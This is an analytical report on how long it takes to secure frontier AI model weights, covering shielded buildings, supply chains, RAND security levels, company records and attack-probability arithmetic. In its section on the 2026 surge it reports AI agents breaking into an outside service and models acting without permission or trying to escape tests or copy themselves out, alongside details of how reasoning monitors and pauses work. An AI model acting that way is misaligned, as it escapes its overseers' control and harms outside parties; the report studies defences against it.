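| Ban on wireless devices | Removing phones and radios, replacing wireless sensors with wired ones | 1–3 months |
| Alarms and guards | Fitting sensors while the hall runs, finding a guard post close enough | 3–6 months |
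| Interlocking entry doors | Building outside the existing doors, if there is floor space | 3–9 months |
| Protected cabling | Laying new conduit and moving one link at a time | 6–12 months |
| Conditioned power | A planned outage for each supply | 6–12 months |
| Shielded racks | Switching off and refitting one row at a time | 1–2 years |
| Shielded enclosure | Emptying the hall, or building a new one | About 2 years |

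The enclosure is the part a developer most needs to design in from the start. The official rules let builders keep an existing brick or concrete wall if it is as strong as the standard requires, but shielding also has to cover the floor, ceiling and doors. In *Leasing SCIF Space*, a law firm's advice to landlords and contractors, Stolley (2025) warns that retrofitting a SCIF may cost more than rebuilding it, and that the occupants have to move out during the work.

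A data hall is harder to enclose than an office because it needs many large duct openings to remove megawatts of heat, while an office has few. Any duct opening larger than 96 square inches, roughly a 25-centimetre square, needs steel bars, a grille or closely spaced baffles, with a hatch for inspecting them. Metal pipes may need a non-conducting section or grounding so that they do not carry signals out. If the cooling engineers finish their design before the security team sees it, one of the two teams has to redo its work.

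The computing time lost while a hall is closed can cost more than the construction. According to Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction*, a SCIF costs between $350 and $1,000 per square foot on average, so a 100,000-square-foot hall would cost $35 million to $100 million, before any extra for cooling. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt US data centre more than $500 million over its life. If closing a working hall costs about as much as opening it late, a year's closure for shielding would cost at least five times as much as the shielding. A developer would usually do better to leave its existing halls running and build a new one for its most sensitive models.

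Shielded racks reduce emissions without any change to the building, but they would not meet the draft standard on their own because it also requires the room to be shielded.

### How long a SCIF takes

Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026) estimates that planning, building and accrediting a SCIF takes 12 to 24 months or longer in most cases. The SCIF builder Adamo Security says that even the smallest projects very rarely finish in under six months. Both companies sell services to people who need SCIFs, so they gain if customers start early, but long estimates could also scare those customers away.

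Stolley gives 12 to 18 months for accreditation alone, but much of the approval process can run alongside design and construction, which could help it fit inside a 12-month project. Under the official rules, an accrediting official approves the concept and a construction security plan before the owner awards the contract, then the final design before construction starts. The security plan covers who may work on the site and how guards check them. The preferred contractors are US companies that use US citizens. They may also use permanent residents and some other legally protected groups, but the official must ensure extra precautions are in place for anyone who is not a US citizen.

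A developer that builds first and seeks approval later may have to open up finished walls. Buying a prefabricated room does not avoid this risk. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns that manufacturers' claims that their products are built to SCIF standards may be inaccurate.

Self-certification under the SL5 draft could save months, but a government agency would not have to accept it. A developer that wants to discuss classified threat warnings in the building would still need to put at least one room through the official process.

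The rules may also change during construction. The Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026) reports that in January 2025 the Director of National Intelligence required all SCIFs to comply with ICD 705 by the end of 2028. Stolley described a 2025 overhaul that would make shielding compulsory and require many existing SCIFs to be rebuilt. But a memo of 4 May 2026 withdrew the requirement for compliance plans. Cushman & Wakefield, writing after that memo, say that the 2021 specifications still apply and that a coming revision will not exempt existing rooms. Their account is probably the better guide to the present rules because it is later. A developer designing a room now should still include full shielding, because the SL5 draft requires it and the revised rules may too.

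A project that starts in October 2026 and takes 12 to 24 months would finish between October 2027 and October 2028. A small room for one protected cluster might therefore be ready before OpenAI's March 2028 target. Planning on two years is safer for a data hall, because the published times are mostly for offices and laboratories.

### How long a large AI data centre takes

Construction times for AI data centres vary far more than those for SCIFs. xAI reported building its first Colossus cluster in 122 days in 2024, inside an existing factory in Memphis. Crusoe began building OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, in June 2024 and announced about 15 months later, in September 2025, that the first two buildings were in operation.

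Those times leave out some earlier steps, such as finding land and arranging electricity. *Turning industrial safety buffers into AI inference sites* (Li, 2026) gives five to eight years for the traditional route to a very large data centre, and six to 18 months for well-chosen industrial land with its own power supply. These are one engineer's estimates in support of his own proposal, so they are a better guide to the range than to a typical case.

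Access to electricity explains much of that range. IFP's *Special Compute Zones* notes that permits for new power plants and transmission lines can take years, and that GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, has reportedly sold out beyond 2030. The Carnegie Endowment found that the time it takes to get power affects a data centre's returns more than energy prices or tax incentives do.

The delay from shielding therefore varies by site. If a new site has to wait three years for a grid connection, builders can finish a SCIF-type hall in that time, and the security work may cause no delay. But if a developer can fill an existing factory with accelerators in four months, two years of shielding and accreditation would determine when it opens. The companies that build fastest have the strongest reason to leave out the security features, and they will also find them hardest to add later.

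### Parts and suppliers

A secure building needs vault doors, seals and foil that blocks radio signals, and Stolley expects supply delays for all of them. A developer can order these early because it knows the door sizes long before it chooses its servers.

The equipment inside the hall takes more work. IAPS warns that attackers can tamper with cables, cooling equipment or power systems before installation, and considers components made in China especially risky. The buyer has to know where each critical part came from, including parts its suppliers bought from others. Thiergart and colleagues recommend that contracts pass the security requirements down to subcontractors and that buyers check even fourth- and fifth-level suppliers. They also recommend using more than one source for critical components where the market allows, and vetting outside staff who develop those components. Each new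 supplier needs its own assessment and contract, so adding a second source makes the system safer but takes longer.

Inspection catches some tampering, but a developer would have to inspect many parts to find a few altered ones. Suppose ten accelerators in a delivery of 10,000 contain a hidden change. If the developer inspects 100 at random, it has only about a 10 per cent chance of finding any of them. For a 95 per cent chance, it would have to inspect roughly 2,600. If each inspection took two hours, ten technicians would need 13 weeks, and they would still miss some changes inside chips. A small sample is enough, however, to check whether a security feature works as designed, because a design fault affects every chip.

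Some of this work would go faster if companies shared it. Nevo proposes that the US Commerce Department map the supply chain from factory to data centre, including shipping routes where someone could tamper with equipment. The government could then keep a list of trusted suppliers and hold reserves of critical components. A reserve could cut waits from months to weeks, although stored accelerators would lose value as new generations arrive. Until such a programme exists, each developer has to investigate many of the same suppliers separately.

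### A secure data centre with existing technology

The estimates so far suggest that a facility able to resist the most capable states takes years. RAND challenged that view in August 2026 with a design for secure inference data centres, which run trained models at SL5. RAND says developers could implement these data centres today with proven technologies, although in 2024 it had judged SL5 out of reach.

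The design protects the weights by removing most of what a normal data centre can do. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, describe a design exercise with a similar result. Comer works at RAND. Their team listed every step in the operation of a data centre, cut the steps and features it did not need, and set strict rules for those that remained. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre brings only limited gains. The team made five choices:

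- The service can be slow and available only some of the time.
- The software is fixed and the computers have no ordinary network connection.
- Engineers design the equipment for this one purpose.
- Few physical objects may enter.
- Few people work on site.

RAND's design has three main technical elements. Partitioning divides the system into separate parts, so an intruder who takes over one does not automatically control the rest. Data diodes, the one-way links described earlier, connect parts where information needs to travel in only one direction. Formal verification proves mathematically that the rules for exchanges between the parts always hold.

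At such a site, a small device might receive the user's text, check that it has the permitted form and send it inwards through a diode. The partition with the weights would run the model and send the answer out through a separate path, where another small device would check its form and limit its size. Neither device would need access to the weights, and the outer one could not send commands back along the outward path.

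Formal verification can prove that a component follows a stated rule for every possible input, while testing checks only the inputs that someone tries. A component that accepts a 64-bit message has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, so testing them all at a billion per second would take 585 years. The proof applies only to the stated rule and a mathematical description of the component, so it would not detect a chip altered at the factory or a signal leaking through the case.

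Proofs are also practical only for small components. In the best-known example, researchers verified seL4, the core of an operating system, in 2009. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of code and took around 20 person-years, including work on new tools. Nevo notes that a leading AI laboratory's software can run to billions of lines. RAND therefore recommends keeping features to a minimum and reserving formal methods for the components that most need them.

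### Why the design does not cover training

A finished model is well suited to fixed software and low-bandwidth network links. Its weights do not change, it can run for months on the same software, and each request and answer may be only a few kilobytes.

Training meets almost none of these conditions. Engineers change the code to fix failed runs or try better ideas, and every change to verified software could require a new proof. Large amounts of data come in, thousands of accelerators exchange results continuously, and the system keeps saving new versions of the weights. Technicians also need regular access to replace failed parts. A site with few visitors and intermittent service could tolerate a broken rack for a week, but a training run that needed the rack might have to stop.

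The weights therefore come from a less protected training cluster. As with confidential computing, the design protects a model well only if the developer deletes the copies left on that cluster or protects them equally, and it cannot undo a theft that happened during training.

The design also suits only part of the draft standard's main use case, a laboratory that is automating its own research. A protected model could suggest experiments and review results if the researchers accepted delays, but it could not train its successor inside the facility. The developer would have to bring in each new version under the site's strict rules for incoming material. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and says the restrictions make it unsuitable for general use.

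### From proven parts to a finished site

"Proven technologies" means that the builders would not have to wait for an invention, not that anyone has combined the parts and tested the result against a state attacker. RAND itself advises starting detailed design and prototyping, which come before construction. If detailed design took six months and a SCIF-type building took another 12 to 24, a project begun in October 2026 would open between April 2028 and April 2029. It could open sooner if the developer already had a suitable building, but could easily take longer if new verified components had to be developed.

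The report therefore shortens the estimate for a facility that runs models, though the work still takes years. The lead time now looks closer to two years of engineering and construction than to five years that include research. The design does not shorten the lead time for a facility that trains them.

A first site could be small. Latitude Media's *EPRI, Nvidia, Prologis and InfraPartners announce collaboration to produce smaller data centers* describes plans for sites of 5 to 20 megawatts next to substations with spare capacity, with at least five pilots in development by the end of 2026. They are meant to bring computing power online quickly, not to protect weights. But a rack of 72 Blackwell accelerators draws roughly 130 kilowatts, so five megawatts could supply about 30 racks and their cooling, which is ample for a security pilot. A site that small would not have to wait for a new power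 plant.

Nevo had already proposed building small sites first in a 2025 plan. US agencies would begin with a feasibility study covering construction requirements, legal powers and existing buildings they could convert. The Defense or Energy Department would then fund or build pilot sites that run models but do not pretrain them (pretraining is the first and largest stage of training). Staff would learn to operate under the restrictions, and engineers would test individual SL5 components before anyone committed to a large design. The pilot sites could also do sensitive work for government clients, so they would be useful even if the larger project never followed.

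Full-scale sites would come last. Nevo expects them to cost tens of billions of dollars, though much of that would probably go on the chips, buildings and power that any big AI data centre needs. He gives no separate price for the pilots. The government would own the sites and run them with private partners, as it does with the Energy Department's national laboratories. He thinks a highly secure AI data centre is unlikely to be built without government support, since a company that pays for such protection on its own would fall behind competitors that do not.

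Prototypes take time, but mistakes are much cheaper to correct in 30 racks than in thousands. If the study took six months, the pilot 18 and the full-scale site 24, the whole programme would take four years, well beyond the two to three that Nevo suggests. The government could shorten this by choosing a large site and ordering its power supply while the pilot is running, because neither depends much on the details of the security design.

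Some possible sites already have guards and fences. RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) compared the power available at 17 Energy Department sites, two private data centres and three retired power plants. Most had moderate potential. The highest-ranked included Pantex in Texas, where the United States assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons, and the Kansas City National Security Campus in Missouri, which makes parts for those weapons. Developers could spend less time on outer security and power at such a site, but they would still have to build the shielded hall.

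## How fast companies have tightened security so far

Most of the lead times given so far are expert estimates or inferences from the kinds of work involved. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have published enough dates to test some of these lead times. The companies reported these dates themselves, and in most cases nobody outside the companies has confirmed that the finished measures work.

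| Case | Commitment or trigger | Completion | Time taken | Published outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard | First policy, 19 September 2023; list of planned controls, 15 October 2024 | 22 May 2025 | 20 months from the policy, 7 from the list | Auditors reviewed an early design |
| Anthropic's company-wide security push | Early April 2026 | Early summer 2026 for most teams | 2–3 months | None |
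| Anthropic's prototype of an isolated working environment | Launched by 2 April 2026 | Target of 30 September; reported on 19 October | About 6 months | None |
| Google DeepMind's Security Level 2+ | 17 April 2026 | No date given | Unknown | None |
| OpenAI's stricter controls for its model Astra | 7 August 2026 | Large training run restarted 28 August; release began 3 September | 3–4 weeks, with some work still paused | None for the weight protections |

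### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) requires stronger protections for more dangerous models. Its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are the company's own scale, so ASL-3 differs from RAND's SL3. Under the 2025 version, ASL-3 security should make the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic announced the finished standard on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 (Crouse 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*).

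Anthropic applied this protection to Opus 4 before establishing that the model needed it. It had decided after the previous model to prepare early, and then could not rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Evaluating a model near such a threshold takes time, so a company that waits for a definite result may start its security work too late.

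The 20 months since Anthropic's first policy are an overestimate of how long the work takes, because for most of that time the company had no model that needed ASL-3. The seven months from October 2024 to May 2025 are a better guide. In October Anthropic published a list of planned controls, many of which were already in place. They included requiring several people to approve access to weights, allowing only approved programs to run on staff computers, and planting fake weight files to catch intruders. By May Anthropic counted more than 100 new controls, and 5.2 per cent of its employees worked in security or related roles, within the 5 to 10 per cent it had planned.

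The October list did not mention a limit on outgoing data, but Anthropic had a preliminary limit running by May. Unless Anthropic left the limit off the list on purpose, the company went from planning to a first version in about seven months or less.

These dates fit RAND's estimate of six to 12 months for SL3, but Anthropic's standard was less demanding than SL3. On 14 May 2025, eight days before activating the standard, Anthropic changed a footnote about which insiders it had to stop. The policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new text excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated ones, defining a sophisticated insider as anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore no longer required protection against the employees best placed to steal the weights,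 whom RAND's SL3 is supposed to cover.

Anthropic called this a minor revision. Critics suspect that the company could not meet the old wording in time. The timing is consistent with that, but also with the company checking its definitions before declaring that it complied. Either way, the seven months show how quickly a company can add controls against outsiders and ordinary staff, but provide little evidence of how long it takes to guard against people with access.

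### The 2026 rewrite and its roadmap

In its earlier policy, Anthropic also promised a future ASL-4 standard that would protect weights against states. It replaced the whole policy on 24 February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Protection at RAND's SL4 is now one of the industry recommendations, and Anthropic has dropped its commitment to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. It still commits to keeping at least its ASL-3 protections for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons.

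Dated goals now appear in a separate roadmap. Anthropic describes them as "not hard commitments but rather public goals" against which it will grade itself in the open. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* gave these results and targets as of 19 October 2026:

- **Isolated working environment.** Anthropic says it "broadly achieved" the prototype described earlier, after moving the target from 15 May to 30 September.
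- **Inference verification.** A prototype checks that the model's outputs really come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic built it to detect tampering, but a check of this kind might also expose an intruder who disguises pieces of the weights as answers.
- **General hardening.** Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. In October it added physical security for data centres, because it is building more of its own.
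- **Records of development work.** By 1 January 2027 it wants central records of all critical development activity, with AI searching them for signs of theft or sabotage by people or models.

Anthropic also met a red-teaming goal more than two months early, but that work tested its filters against biological weapons, not its defenses against theft. Its automated system matched or beat the best human attack in all 24 comparisons and took one or two days, while the human contest had taken weeks or months. Automation might also speed up testing of weight security, but nobody has shown this yet.

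Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expects to have met most of the goals in its roadmap by then. But the deadline for general hardening, the goal most directly concerned with weight theft, is several months later.

### Google DeepMind's recommended levels

Google DeepMind published its first safety framework in May 2024 and, as Google DeepMind (2025) explained, added a recommended security level for each dangerous capability in February 2025. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the version of 17 April, currently recommends:

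| What the model can do | Recommended level |
|---|---|
| Give enough help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or manipulation to cause severe additional harm | SL2+ |
| Has already made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | SL3 |
| Do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | SL4 |

Google DeepMind created SL2+ by adding measures against insiders and well-funded criminals to RAND's SL2. These include background checks, isolated environments for untrusted data, and a team that can respond to incidents at any hour. A developer can introduce most of them within a year. The company accepts that states may want a model that is good at cyberattacks, but argues that automated defences would limit the damage from a theft and that stronger security would slow innovation too much.

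The condition for SL3 is met once a model has sped up AI development, but SL3 takes six to 12 months to build. A company that waited for proof of the speedup would leave its most valuable model under weaker protection during that time. Google DeepMind sets earlier alert thresholds to avoid this, but its framework does not specify how many months in advance they trigger, so it is unclear whether they give enough warning.

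Google DeepMind allows itself a large exception to its recommended levels, under which it may judge its security adequate because it matches what other companies apply to similar models. If every competitor protected such models at SL2, the company could apply SL2 where its own table recommends SL3. It argues that strong security at one company achieves little if an equally capable model is easy to steal elsewhere. That is a reasonable argument for coordination, but the exception also lets the least careful developer influence the standard for the rest.

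No version of the framework gives a date by which the company will reach a given security level, so its record cannot be used to test the lead-time estimates.

### The surge of 2026

OpenAI tightened security fastest after two warning signs. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. Staff then examined each workload before letting it resume. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its coming model Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, which it defines as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the same day that OpenAI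 was pausing internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

Eleven days later, some Astra training met the new requirements, but a significant number of workloads were still waiting. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The company restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August and began releasing Astra on 3 September. Fortune (2026) reported that the pauses had delayed the release by some weeks.

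OpenAI took three weeks from announcement to restart, much less than most estimates for similar work. It probably managed this by stopping the affected research, which removed the usual conflict between security staff and researchers who need their tools. It also set the new requirements while it was meeting them. Its safety framework had a security standard for models with "high" abilities but left the standard for "critical" models for later. A company that sets its own standard during an emergency can finish quickly, but outsiders then have no earlier text to judge the result against.

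Anthropic's push began earlier and covered more of the company. In a post of 31 August, Anthropic said its security team had started the work in early April because the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Mythos was now worth stealing, and staff were using large numbers of AI agents that existing access controls were not built for. Roughly 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left their training projects to work on security or safeguards, and product teams stopped work on most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

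By Anthropic's account, most of the transferred engineers' work was finished before July, though ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented the transfer as a current step in the company's response to its July incidents. The two or three months are therefore the lead time for a planned effort that had priority over other work, not for an emergency repair.

### Which steps protected the weights

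The companies described the surge as a single effort, but some steps made the weights harder to steal, while others stopped the companies' own agents from attacking outside systems.

| Step | Company | Effect on weight theft | Effect on the company's own agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger weight protections and encryption | OpenAI | Direct | Makes it harder for a model to copy itself out |
| Fewer people and programs with standing access to weights | Anthropic | Direct | Limits agents that use those accounts |
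| Clusters that block outgoing traffic by default | Anthropic | Direct | Direct |
| Research work isolated from the internet | OpenAI | Closes some routes out | Direct |
| Software that blocks attempts to escape a test | Anthropic | Little | Direct |
| Monitoring of models' reasoning and actions | OpenAI | Only if an agent is the thief | Direct |
| Sealed test environments at outside evaluators | Anthropic | Little | Direct |

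OpenAI listed weight protection and encryption among its new controls in its 7 August statement but explained neither. Its later posts focus on agents. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out two dangers that the safeguards must cover, criminals misusing the model and the model acting without permission, but does not include theft of the weights. The record therefore shows that OpenAI can contain its agents within weeks, but gives almost no information about how well the company now protects its weights.

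OpenAI's monitoring aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. An agent sending out the 2 TB file from the earlier example at one gigabit per second would need 4.4 hours, so a pause after an hour would interrupt the copy. At ten gigabits per second, the copy would take 27 minutes and could finish before an alert. If an administrator copied the file by hand, the monitor would have no model reasoning to read.

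The monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI estimates that it needs about 20 per cent as much computing as the models being monitored, so a developer running those models on 10,000 accelerators would need about 2,000 more. A developer that budgets for this as weight security would spend most of the money on purposes other than protecting weights.

Anthropic's spring work did more to protect the weights. The work included blocking outgoing traffic by default and removing standing access, two of the quick measures described earlier, and the company finished most of it in about the time estimated for such measures. It did not publish how many accounts lost access or how many exceptions remain. After the July incidents, Anthropic also turned its attention to agents. It paused its outside hacking tests and resumed them by the end of August, with rules that require evaluators to seal the test environment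 and check the seal before each evaluation.

These cases don't test the estimates for slow measures, because neither company reported a new chip feature, a shielded building or a completed air gap. Anthropic's prototype of an isolated environment comes closest.

### Pressure from regulators and standards

Laws have begun to require companies to describe their security, though companies still decide much of the content. Signatories of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must set a security goal that specifies which attackers their protections should stop. The goal must cover insiders and non-state outside attackers, which seems broader than Anthropic's 2025 standard. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers and fine them under the EU's AI Act, so it can ask for evidence that a company would not publish.

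California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has written a sample safety framework that combines this law with the European code. METR notes that the code calls for a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the code defines as going beyond best practice. That could push companies to improve, but it would be hard for a regulator to enforce without a more exact test. NIST's draft guidance on AI data centres could eventually supply some of the detail.

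### What outsiders can verify

Critics complain that the companies' plans are too vague for anyone to show later that a company missed them. A promise of "enhanced" weight protection, for example, specifies no date, attacker or test. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new SL2+ level but finds the section on governance thin and says that the framework relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

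The other complaint is that companies can change a promise before it binds them. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* questions what a commitment means if the company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company cannot simply update its policy at any time. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them. Anthropic also publishes old versions, often with the changes marked, which let outsiders compare the wording about insiders. This fairly answers the charge of secrecy, but not the worry that everyone who approves a change belongs to the company that benefits from it.

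Unclear wording also makes compliance hard to judge. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the policy promises protection against corporate spies, that such spies could work at the cloud companies hosting the weights, and that Anthropic probably cannot stop them. The May 2025 amendment excludes insiders with access, which could be read to include the cloud companies' staff, but critics call that an extreme stretch of the word "insider". Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders, but it has not published evidence that they comply.

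Companies have a good reason to withhold some details, because a list of unfinished controls would help a thief. Anthropic removes parts of its public roadmap to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. It gives the full version to all full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. But a company could publish the date of an outside test, the class of attacker imitated and whether the testers reached the weights, without revealing their methods.

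Few such tests are publicly documented. Anthropic holds security certificates such as ISO 27001, for which auditors check that a company runs an orderly security programme. These certificates do not establish that a particular attacker would fail to get the weights. Auditors who reviewed an early design of the ASL-3 controls suggested important improvements, but Anthropic has not published their reports. METR's review of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident examined the agents' behaviour. At the end of August, Anthropic was still planning a METR review of its own incidents.

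Companies do report some of their own security failures. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report disclosed that a few contractors had used a flaw to obtain a key to its models, including Mythos Preview. The route stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights. But the company learned about it from an outside tip, which suggests that its own monitoring had missed the misuse.

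Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic has also committed to placing independent evaluators inside the company, with more access than outside testers usually get, and plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support this. It has not said whether these evaluators will test how well the weights are protected. Until someone tests this, the companies' dates are evidence of how fast they install controls, but not of whether those controls would stop the attackers they were built for.

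## Whether quick measures matter against the most capable states

Most measures that companies have finished within months, such as shorter access lists and second approvals, come from the levels RAND designed against criminals and insiders. A developer that expects a top-priority state operation (OC5) in the next year or two has little else to use, because new chips and shielded buildings will arrive too late. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed completely about what such measures would achieve. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was enough to stop every attacker, while others claimed that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

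Even the quick measures are probably incomplete. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* adds that Reuters could not verify the report. The report does fit the earlier public estimates.

### Why a state may get in anyway

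Pessimists point to the many ways a state could steal the weights. If it can't recruit one of the 30 people with access, it can tamper with a server before delivery or hide a back door in a supplier's update. RAND wrote in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Most quick measures consist of those products and practices.

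A state also has tools from earlier operations. RAND cites a press report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and a statement by the FBI's director implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers. Organisations of that size build an attack method once and use it many times. If a flaw in a web browser costs $500,000 to find and an agency uses it in 20 operations, the cost is $25,000 per operation. A developer that assumes each attack costs the full price will therefore overestimate its safety.

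In its analysis, RAND mostly assumes that the attacking state has to work in secret. A government that wants a model from a data centre on its own territory may be able to send the police instead, and requiring a second person to approve access would do little to stop them.

Pessimists also doubt that companies will adopt measures strict enough to work. In their experience, a company that hears what real protection would cost often chooses something weaker and treats it as equivalent. They would rather developers prepare for the consequences of a theft, or not build models they cannot protect. It is hard to persuade a company to prepare for a theft, because its managers would have to accept that the security they are paying for will probably fail.

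### Why closing some routes may still help

Optimists argue that quick measures matter because even the most advanced states have limited attention and seldom carry out operations on the OC5 scale. If a developer leaves the easy routes open, a state can steal the weights in a routine operation. Closing those routes forces the state to decide whether the model is worth taking its best specialists away from other targets.

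The state also risks losing its hacking tools. RAND notes that using a flaw in widely used software can expose the flaw, and the maker may then fix it for all users. An agency might accept that loss to steal a model that speeds up weapons research, but not to steal a slightly better chatbot.

Attacks with more steps give the defender more chances to notice. Suppose an intruder has a 5 per cent chance of being caught at each step. The chance of discovery is 26 per cent for an attack with six steps and 46 per cent for one with 12. Detection helps only if it happens before the copying is finished, but the espionage cases in *M-Trends 2026* went undetected for a median of 122 days.

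Another argument for quick measures applies even if the top states can always steal the weights. A state that steals a dangerous model has its own reasons to keep it away from terrorists and criminals, so theft by two governments is less dangerous than theft by two governments and 20 criminal groups. The argument is weaker if the state guards its copy badly, since others could then steal that copy.

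Criminal groups may also be gaining abilities that only states used to have. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which covers misuse of its models from December 2025 to August 2026, concludes that AI has removed the gap in labour and tools between state operations and individual attackers. Anthropic sells both the models and the safeguards it describes, so it isn't neutral. If it is even partly right, a developer should expect more attackers to try the difficult software attacks. AI gives them less help with planting an agent on the staff or intercepting a delivery of servers.

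### The arithmetic of routes

A small calculation shows where the two sides differ. All the probabilities are invented for illustration. If an attacker tries several independent routes with yearly chances of success *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the chance that at least one works is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)…

A lesser attacker can use stolen logins, flaws in ordinary software, or a bribed employee. Each route has a 30 per cent chance of success in a year, and quick measures cut that to 5 per cent. A top state can use the same three routes and two more, through hardware and the supply chain. Quick measures leave each of those two at 30 per cent.

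| Attacker | Yearly chance of theft before quick measures | Yearly chance after |
|---|---|---|
| Lesser attacker, three routes | 66% | 14% |
| Top state, five routes | 83% | 58% |

The quick measures cut the lesser attacker's chance of stealing the weights by more than three quarters and the state's by less than a third. Real safety against the state would take far more. If the aim were for a top-priority operation to fail 80 to 90 per cent of the time over two years, each of the five routes could have only a 1 to 2 per cent chance of success per year, and no quick measure can get the hardware route that low.

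The result for the state changes greatly with the assumptions:

| Assumption | State's yearly chance before | State's yearly chance after |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent routes with fixed effort | 83% | 58% |
| Routes succeed or fail together as far as their chances allow | 30% | 30% |
| The state moves effort to the two open routes and raises each to 45% | 83% | 74% |
| Outbound limits and monitoring also halve the chance on the two open routes | 83% | 38% |
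| One chance in five that the state gives the model top priority | 69% | 23% |

The routes are probably not fully independent, meaning that an attacker who fails on one learns something about its chances on the others. A careless security team tends to be careless everywhere, and a single login system may protect several routes. In the extreme case, the state succeeds only if its best route works, so closing the other three achieves nothing. The same is true if the state tries only the most promising route.

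A state that finds three routes closed will also move people to the other two. If this raises the chance of success on each from 30 to 45 per cent, most of the benefit disappears, and at about 56 per cent all of it does. How much a state can raise these chances depends on what limits it on each route. More engineers may find more flaws in a supplier's software, but they cannot make a developer order new servers sooner, so a team that wants to intercept a delivery may have to wait.

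The fourth case favours the optimists. RAND's feasibility scores count an attack as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker needs further steps to steal them. A back door in a supplier's update gets the state into the cluster, but the state still has to move terabytes out. A cap on outgoing data and an alert on unusual reads of the weight files apply to every intruder who uses the network, however they got in. If these measures also halve the chance of success on the hardware and supply chain routes, the total falls to 38 per cent.

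The halving is a guess, and it would overstate the protection against a technician who leaves with a drive or an intruder who controls the gateway. But the case suggests that, against a state, developers should prefer quick measures that restrict how the weights can leave. These help even against attack routes the developer hasn't thought of, while stronger passwords help only against stolen logins.

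In the last case, the state treats the model as a routine target four times out of five and uses only the three ordinary routes. Quick measures then cut the overall risk by two thirds. This estimate is probably too favourable, because RAND thinks that standard state operations (OC4) can also use some of the advanced routes. The assumption that the model is usually a routine target is also the one most likely to change. A state that sees a model doing the work of a whole research laboratory has good reason to make it a top priority, and quick measures will then reduce the risk much less than they did a year earlier.

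### What a delay is worth

Delaying a theft reduces the harm it does, even if it eventually succeeds, because rivals improve their own models in the meantime. The gap between American and Chinese models gives a rough idea of how long a stolen American model would stay ahead of Chinese ones. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* finds that China's best models score about as well on dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. IAPS's *After Mythos* puts the gap at roughly seven to eight months. Most leading Chinese companies publish their best models' weights, so these figures also roughly show how far open models trail closed American ones.

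If the state in the example attacks continuously from the day the model exists, with the same chance of success each day, its yearly chances translate into these times:

| Measure of delay | Before quick measures | After |
|---|---|---|
| Time by which half of such operations succeed | 4.7 months | 9.6 months |
| Chance of theft within 6.5 months | 62% | 37% |
| Average head start gained, counting failures as zero | 2.3 months | 1.3 months |

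Quick measures reduce the average head start a state gains from theft by 44 per cent, although they reduce the yearly chance of theft by only 30 per cent. Many of the remaining thefts happen after the state would have had an equally good model anyway. The yearly chance of theft therefore understates the value of these measures for a model that will soon be out of date.

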